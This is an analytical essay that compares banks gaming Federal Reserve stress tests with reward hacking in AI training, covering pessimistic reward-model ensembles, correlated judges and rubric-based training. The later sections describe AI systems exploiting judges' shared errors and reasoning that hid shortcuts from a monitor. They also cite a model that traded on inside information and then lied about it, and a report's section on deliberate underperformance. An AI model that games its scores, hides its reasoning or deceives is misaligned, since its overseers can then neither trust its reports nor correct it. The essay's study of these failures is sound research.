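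On this evidence, banks have responded to the risk weights by moving the riskiest part of company lending to investors who can afford to lose money. This is better than the conduits of 2007, whose guarantees left nearly all the risk with the banks. But banks now rely on others to tell them what the loans are worth. In 2025 JPMorgan lost about $170 million on lending to Tricolor, a subprime car lender that collapsed amid allegations that it had pledged the same loans to several banks. A 35% cushion doesn't protect a bank if the loans pledged to it don't exist. Funds may also draw on their bank credit lines all at once in a crisis, and risk weights designed for credit losses barely reflect this danger.

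### How the stress test sets capital

The Federal Reserve ran its first big stress test in early 2009, when investors distrusted banks' own estimates of their losses. It tested 19 institutions and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Since 2020 the Fed has used its yearly test to set part of each large bank's capital requirement.

The Federal Reserve writes a scenario, typically with unemployment rising to 10% and steep falls in house and share prices. It then uses its own models, with detailed data from the banks on their loans and securities, to project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The result determines the stress capital buffer:

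buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends,

with every term a percentage of risk-weighted assets and a minimum buffer of 2.5%.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and common equity of 13%. In the scenario it earns $50 billion before losses, but loses $60 billion on loans and $20 billion on trading. Its equity falls by $30 billion, taking its ratio to a low of 10%. The buffer is this 3-point fall plus half a point for $5 billion of planned dividends, or 3.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum and, say, a 2% surcharge for a very large bank brings the requirement to 10%, or $100 billion. If the bank falls below that level, the rules restrict its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

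A bank can't lower this number by choosing a different model, because the models belong to the Federal Reserve. But it can choose positions whose risk the models understate, and every dollar of loss that the models miss lowers its capital requirement by a dollar. To do this deliberately, a bank must know what the models miss. Suppose a mortgage model uses a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house, but leaves out the cost of flood insurance. A bank that knows the equation could lend more on flood-prone coasts and earn higher interest without raising its projected losses.

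Before October 2025 the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms and published loss rates for broad groups of loans, but not the full equations. In a 2013 speech, Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, gave a second reason for not publishing them. If banks copied the Federal Reserve's model for their own tests, they might all overlook the same risk, an outcome he called a "model monoculture".

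The stress test was partly predictable despite its secrecy. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. A bank could therefore learn a good deal about the test from its own earlier results, but less about how the models would treat an asset it had never held.

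### The dispute over publishing the models

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise its stress test, and banking groups sued it the same month. They argued that the test in effect sets a binding capital rule, and that the law entitles the public to comment on such rules before they apply. The two sides agreed in May 2025 to pause the case while the Federal Reserve prepared to disclose its models, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. In October the Federal Reserve published the models for comment, along with the next year's scenarios. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that the documents cover equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. Bowman said she was disappointed that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

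Bowman also argues that publication will make the test more accurate. In testimony published by the Federal Reserve (2026), she said that the changes would address shortcomings in the models and make capital requirements less volatile. Outsiders can find mistakes only in a model they can see, and banks have the strongest motive to look. But a bank has no reason to report a mistake that lowers its projected losses, so banks' comments are likely to correct only the errors that make the test too harsh. JPMorgan's traders similarly had little reason to question a spreadsheet that halved their measured risk.

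The industry's complaint about volatility has more support. The tested banks' average capital ratio fell by 2.3 percentage points in the 2023 test, 2.8 in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. Some of this variation comes from changes in the scenarios and in the group of banks tested, so a bank's requirement can change even when its risk doesn't. A bank that can't predict its requirement may hold extra capital as a precaution, which costs its owners money but makes the bank safer.

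Barr set out his objections in April and October 2025. He expects banks to adjust their holdings to the published models and to copy those models in their own risk management. He also expects the Federal Reserve's modelling to get worse, because it will be slower to make major changes if it must consult the public on each one.

The last of these worries has a precedent. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big US mortgage companies, had a capital requirement based on a published stress test, which their regulator wrote into its rules in 2001. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the model's equations while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both flaws made the test badly underestimate mortgage losses, and the government had to take over both companies in September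 2008. The study does not show that the companies gamed the model, and a secret model that nobody updated would have failed in the same way. But a regulator can update a secret model without asking anyone, and the new rules for the Federal Reserve make updating its models harder.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams argue that keeping regulators' stress-test models secret deters gaming but can also deter useful lending, because a bank may avoid a good loan for fear that the hidden model will treat it as risky.

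An invented example shows the trade-off between keeping the stress-test model secret and publishing it. Suppose a bank that fails the test loses $12. A good loan earns $3 for the bank and for society, but the model wrongly fails 30% of its versions. A bad loan earns shareholders $4 and costs society $5, but the model wrongly passes 10% of its versions. If the model is secret, the bank makes neither loan, since even the good one would lose an average of $0.60 (3 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.60). If the model is public, the bank checks each version first and makes only the loans that pass.

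| Average gain to society | Secret model | Public model, one version of each loan | Public model, twenty versions of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good loan | $0 | $2.10 | $3.00 |
| Bad loan | $0 | −$0.50 | −$4.39 |
| Total | $0 | $1.60 | −$1.39 |

If a bank has only one version of each loan, publishing the model is better for society. If it has twenty to choose from, it has an 88% chance of finding a bad loan that the model passes. Publication should therefore be most dangerous for trading positions, which a bank can assemble in thousands of ways, and least dangerous for ordinary loans, where it must find a borrower for each one. Armstrong and Brigo's computer search for option portfolios with no measured risk involved trading positions.

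### The rules of September 2026

The Federal Reserve finalised the changes to its stress tests by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr again voted against them. The fullest account is 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published in Chinese on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Every year the Federal Reserve will ask for public comment on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count. This makes it harder to build a position that looks safe in the test, because it must do well in both shocks, although banks will see drafts of the shocks in advance.

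From 2028 the buffer will also depend on the average of a bank's last two results. If x₍t₎ is this year's result, the change in the average from one year to the next is

(x₍t₎ + x₍t−1₎)/2 − (x₍t−1₎ + x₍t−2₎)/2 = (x₍t₎ − x₍t−2₎)/2.

If results vary randomly around a steady level, the yearly change in a two-year average is typically half as large as the change in a single year's result. The Federal Reserve estimates that averaging will reduce volatility by about 50%, with no material effect on the overall level of capital. However, a bank that takes on more risk will at first see only half of the increase in its requirement. The sixty-day average in the 1996 trading rules had a similar effect over a much shorter period.

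Barr said the changes would significantly weaken the test and therefore banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the Federal Reserve should stop using the test to set capital and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would remove most of the reason for gaming the test, but the Federal Reserve would need another way to make a bank with a bad result raise capital.

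### What the coming tests could show

Banks responded to the test even while the models were secret. Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress tests and small business lending*, found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending away from riskier areas and charged more for it. Regulators would want this reaction if the models measured risk correctly. Other researchers have found that tested banks' capital ratios rose more than other banks' ratios in the quarter from which a test starts, then fell back, which looks more like an attempt to appear safer for the test. Because the models were secret, neither finding shows how banks behave once they can read the equations.

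Researchers can compare banks' behaviour before and after the models were released in October 2025. The incentive to adjust should grow from 2027, because the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until then. Banks at the 2.5% minimum buffer are a useful comparison group because they gain nothing from a lower projected loss. If Barr is right, banks above the minimum will shift towards assets that pay high interest relative to the losses the models project, and banks at the minimum will not. Researchers outside the Federal Reserve can track this only roughly, through quarterly accounts, but its own staff have loan-by-loan data.

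If the losses banks project in their own stress tests move closer to the Federal Reserve's projections for the same portfolios, the banks are probably copying its models. If Bowman is right, the Federal Reserve's models should become more accurate as outsiders comment on them. The Federal Reserve could measure this each year by putting actual unemployment and house prices into the previous year's model and comparing the projected losses with the losses banks had. In calm years, this comparison would be little evidence of how accurate the models are in a severe recession. The new capital rules may take effect at about the same time, and they would also change what banks want to hold.

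The Federal Reserve could find out sooner whether banks are choosing assets to suit its published models by keeping a second set of models secret and running both sets on the same portfolios each year. The secret models would not affect any bank's capital requirement, so the Federal Reserve could change them without public comment. If the losses projected by the published models fell steadily relative to those from the secret ones, and fell most at banks with the least capital to spare, banks would probably be choosing assets this way.

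## What the banking record implies for conservative proxies in AI

AI developers face a problem much like the Federal Reserve's with its published stress-test models. They train a system to do well on a score that only approximates what they want, and the system can score well without doing what they want. A common defence is to make the score deliberately pessimistic, as regulators did when they built margins into value-at-risk.

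### How a pessimistic score works

A language model is a program that writes text. After it has learned from a large collection of documents, its developers train it further to give answers that people prefer. People can't rate millions of answers, so they compare some thousands of pairs, and the developers fit a second program, called a reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

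P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer that scores two points more wins 88% of the time.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model over many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more common. They usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

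A reward model learns from limited data, so it overrates some bad answers, and both methods favour those answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

The pessimistic remedy, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes it, is to assign a lower reward when the reward model is uncertain. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how much they disagree. Developers then use the lowest of the scores, or the average minus a penalty:

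score = average − λ × standard deviation,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This is a lower confidence bound. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists such bounds and ensembles among the existing defences against overoptimisation, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a new method that uses the lowest reward in an ensemble.

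The table scores three invented answers with four reward models and λ = 1.

| Answer | True quality | Four scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 | 6, 7, 8, 7 | 7.0 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Bad, and two models overrate it | 5 | 10, 10, 5, 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Bad, and all four overrate it | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Between the good answer and the one that two models overrate, the plain average picks the bad answer and both pessimistic rules pick the good one. But neither rule corrects for the answer that all four models overrate, and the penalty increases that answer's lead over the good one from 2 points to 2.7. The 1996 multiplier had the same weakness at UBS. The bank's value-at-risk treated its hedged super-senior tranches as riskless, so multiplying it by three added no capital for them.

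### Judges that make the same mistakes

How much pessimism helps therefore depends on how often the scorers are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven developers. Each acted as a judge on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

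n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges gave unanimous answers to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so a penalty for disagreement would have been zero on those 29. People also disagree on Kohli's questions, and the panel included older models such as GPT-4o, so the figure of two votes may not hold for other tasks. It stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other sets of questions, including one on choosing the better of two answers.

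In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain why disagreement can't reveal shared errors. Suppose judge j gives an answer the score

s₍j₎ = q + c + u₍j₎,

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the judges share and u₍j₎ is the judge's own error. The judges disagree only because of the u terms. If c were 2 points higher and q 2 points lower, every score would be the same. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore separate a good answer from one that all the judges overrate, and the developer needs some outside evidence of quality.

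They also bound how much a search can exploit the error that remains after averaging. If that error has variance v and its extremes are no more common than under a normal distribution, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any error shared by all answers to the question. The table shows this bound for judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. It uses Kohli's correlation, which comes from a different kind of task, so the numbers are only illustrative.

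| Judges | Largest average overrating, best of 32 answers | Best of 12,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Nine with independent errors | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Nine with a correlation of 0.39 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Any number with a correlation of 0.39 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Nine correlated judges leave about twice as much room for overrating as nine independent ones, and adding more of the same kind hardly helps.

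Afrin and Shihab then compared scoring rules on 120 school maths problems, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them all. For 44 problems, at least one answer was correct. The answer with the highest average score was correct on 12 problems. Two pessimistic rules, which used the lowest score or penalised disagreement between judges, each chose a correct answer on 13, a difference that could be due to chance. The single judge that had done best beforehand chose a correct answer on 9. Using five judges instead of one gave about 3 more correct answers per 100 problems and reduced the overrating of the chosen answer. The test covers one task and one weak language model, so it can't rule out a benefit from pessimism elsewhere.

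### What training does to a judge

Kohli's judges and the maths test involved no training against the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that are trained against a score. A judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward depends on which criteria it credits. The study trained the same kind of model with a weaker judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76 to 82% of criteria, and with a better one, which agreed on 92%. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, quality with the weaker judge peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the better judge, quality was still improving at the end of training.

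*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that rubric judges err mostly by accepting criteria that an answer doesn't meet. On science questions, a weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. But judges who worked without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions, which suggests that the rubric itself was flawed, and a better judge wouldn't fix that.

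These experiments used single judges, so they show how fast training exploits an error but not how much an ensemble would slow it down. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and observe how training responds. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training exploited six of eight planted biases, taking between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

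### The first experiments with ensembles

The evidence from 2023 was more encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement to label pairs of answers. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same labelled data, each from a different random starting point.

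In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, the ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its models led to no overoptimisation, while taking the plain average led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but also needed a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01, to remove it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the system then learned much less.

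Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and got more mixed results. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five separately pretrained models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on answers like those in their training data. But when two reward models with different pretraining picked the best of 16 new answers to the same question, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. On a summarising task, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those chosen by a single reward model. In most tests, averaging the ensemble's scores worked as well as the pessimistic rules or slightly better, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

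The researchers also found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training for helpfulness, about half of all answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty near the border between good and bad answers but underestimate it for answers unlike anything in the training data.

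The two studies' results may differ partly because of their labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which gives reward models no consistent bias to learn, but people's preferences can contain one. Banks' risk models had a similar weakness. They overstated risk in calm markets and understated it from 2007 to 2009, when conditions no longer resembled their data.

### Position choice, model choice and placement in training

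Jon Danielsson, who applied Goodhart's law to risk models in 2002, has written about AI and financial rules with Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. In a policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that AI lets private firms optimise against existing regulatory frameworks. They add in a World Commerce Review column, *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, that AI excels at finding regulatory arbitrage and may comply with the rules in ways the authorities would not like. Both pieces are about firms that use AI to get around financial rules. Neither these pieces nor the reward-model studies compare value-at-risk with a reward model, so the comparison is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence.

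The problem of position choice carries over directly to AI. A bank chose assets whose risk the measure missed, and a trained system comes to produce answers whose faults the judges miss. In both cases the score may be accurate for everything it was built on. The conservative margin fails because it depends on the measure's own estimate of its uncertainty, which is wrong for the positions or answers that matter. A bank could also enlarge its hidden bet without raising value-at-risk. Similarly, once all the reward models favour longer summaries, training can keep lengthening them while the uncertainty penalty stays near zero.

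In AI, model choice mainly belongs to the developer, who picks the judges, the rubric, λ and the test of success. Developers often choose a cheap judge because a better one costs much more to run. Afrin and Shihab compared two stronger judges as stand-ins for true quality. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so a developer could report success or failure depending on which judge it used. Banks had the same freedom when they estimated default rates for companies that almost never default.

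AI companies also choose the measure when they assess the risks of their own models. Anthropic (2025) concluded in an October 2025 assessment that its model Claude Opus 4 did not cross one of the company's own risk thresholds, so the report was not yet "load-bearing" under its safety policy. Anthropic asked an internal team and an outside evaluator, METR, to review the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise measures the company's model against levels that Google defined, with separate sections on outside testing.

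Neither document is evidence that a company skewed its results. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low estimate of risk, as a bank does when it wants to hold less capital. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error is a warning, because a company that rechecks a risk assessment only when the result would delay a release will tend to keep the errors that make its model look safe.

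The AI parallel to placement is behaviour moving outside what the score covers. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. According to Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

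If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, this was one small run that Google analysed after the fact, and it did not lead to a production model. The penalty was also an ordinary one, not a pessimistic score.

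### Differences between a bank and a trained system

Banks know the capital rule, lobby to change it and calculate their own score. A trained language model does none of these by default, because its developers choose, compute and apply the score. Banking evidence that depends on motive, such as under-reporting when capital is scarce, therefore has no direct counterpart in training. Reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour through rewards far more directly than a supervisor can change a bank's, so a developer who gets the score right has a stronger tool. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) argues that carrots and sticks do not work with AI, which "does not care about bonuses or punishment". That applies to fines and the threat of losing a licence, but not to rewards in training.

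A proxy can be gamed even if nobody intends it. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a format that the judges overrate, and each training step raises the odds of that format by 5%. After 94 steps, about half the answers use it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure the training pressures that make some model traits more common than others. If the method works at scale, developers might detect such a shift before it shows up in the answers.

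The difference in motive between banks and AI models may also shrink. Google's report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, which would be closer to a bank misleading its supervisor. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) cites an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model instructed to obey securities law traded on inside information and lied about it. The experiment doesn't show that a model in training would try to mislead its judges, but it gives us less reason to assume that it wouldn't.

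Training also searches much more intensively than a trading desk does. JPMorgan's traders needed months and willing counterparties to build their position. Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions in about 700 hours of AI chip time, or a fifth of a second per answer. Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the model that produces the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did, and that scores rose while quality fell at that greater distance. The closest banking example is Armstrong and Brigo's search for option portfolios with no measured risk, which succeeded on every day they tried.

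This difference strengthens the case for a limit that doesn't depend on any judge, such as a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty works somewhat like the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, and it is just as blunt because it also holds back good changes. The results of Coste and colleagues suggest that combining a small KL penalty with a pessimistic score works better than using either alone.

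Checking the score is harder in AI than in banking. A trading desk learns its profit or loss every day, so a supervisor can count exceptions, even if one year's count is weak evidence. Nobody learns the true quality of many of the answers a language model gives. Developers often use a stronger judge as a substitute, but its mistakes look the same in the data as mistakes that all the weaker judges share. The stronger judge can also be fooled along with the weaker ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes training against judges that reason before scoring, in which the answers also fooled the stronger judge meant to supply the true scores.

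Afrin and Shihab suggest using two independent sources of truth, such as an exact check and a separate judge, to estimate how far a search could overrate an answer. Their estimate was valid on the maths problems but not informative with 80 pairs of answers, and they calculate that it would need about 100,000. A bank's backtest uses 250 days. Computers can verify 100,000 pairs of answers to maths and programming tasks, but they can't do the same for medical advice or essays.

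Developers have some advantages over a bank supervisor. They can read every answer, change judges overnight without public comment and keep part of the checking hidden from training, much as the Federal Reserve long hid its models from banks. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing program with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which reward hacking occurred. Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model, while a supervisor who discovers a bank's hidden losses can't return the bank to the positions it held the quarter before. In the run with the cheap judge, quality peaked at step 200, and a developer who tracked HealthBench scores could have kept the version saved at that point.
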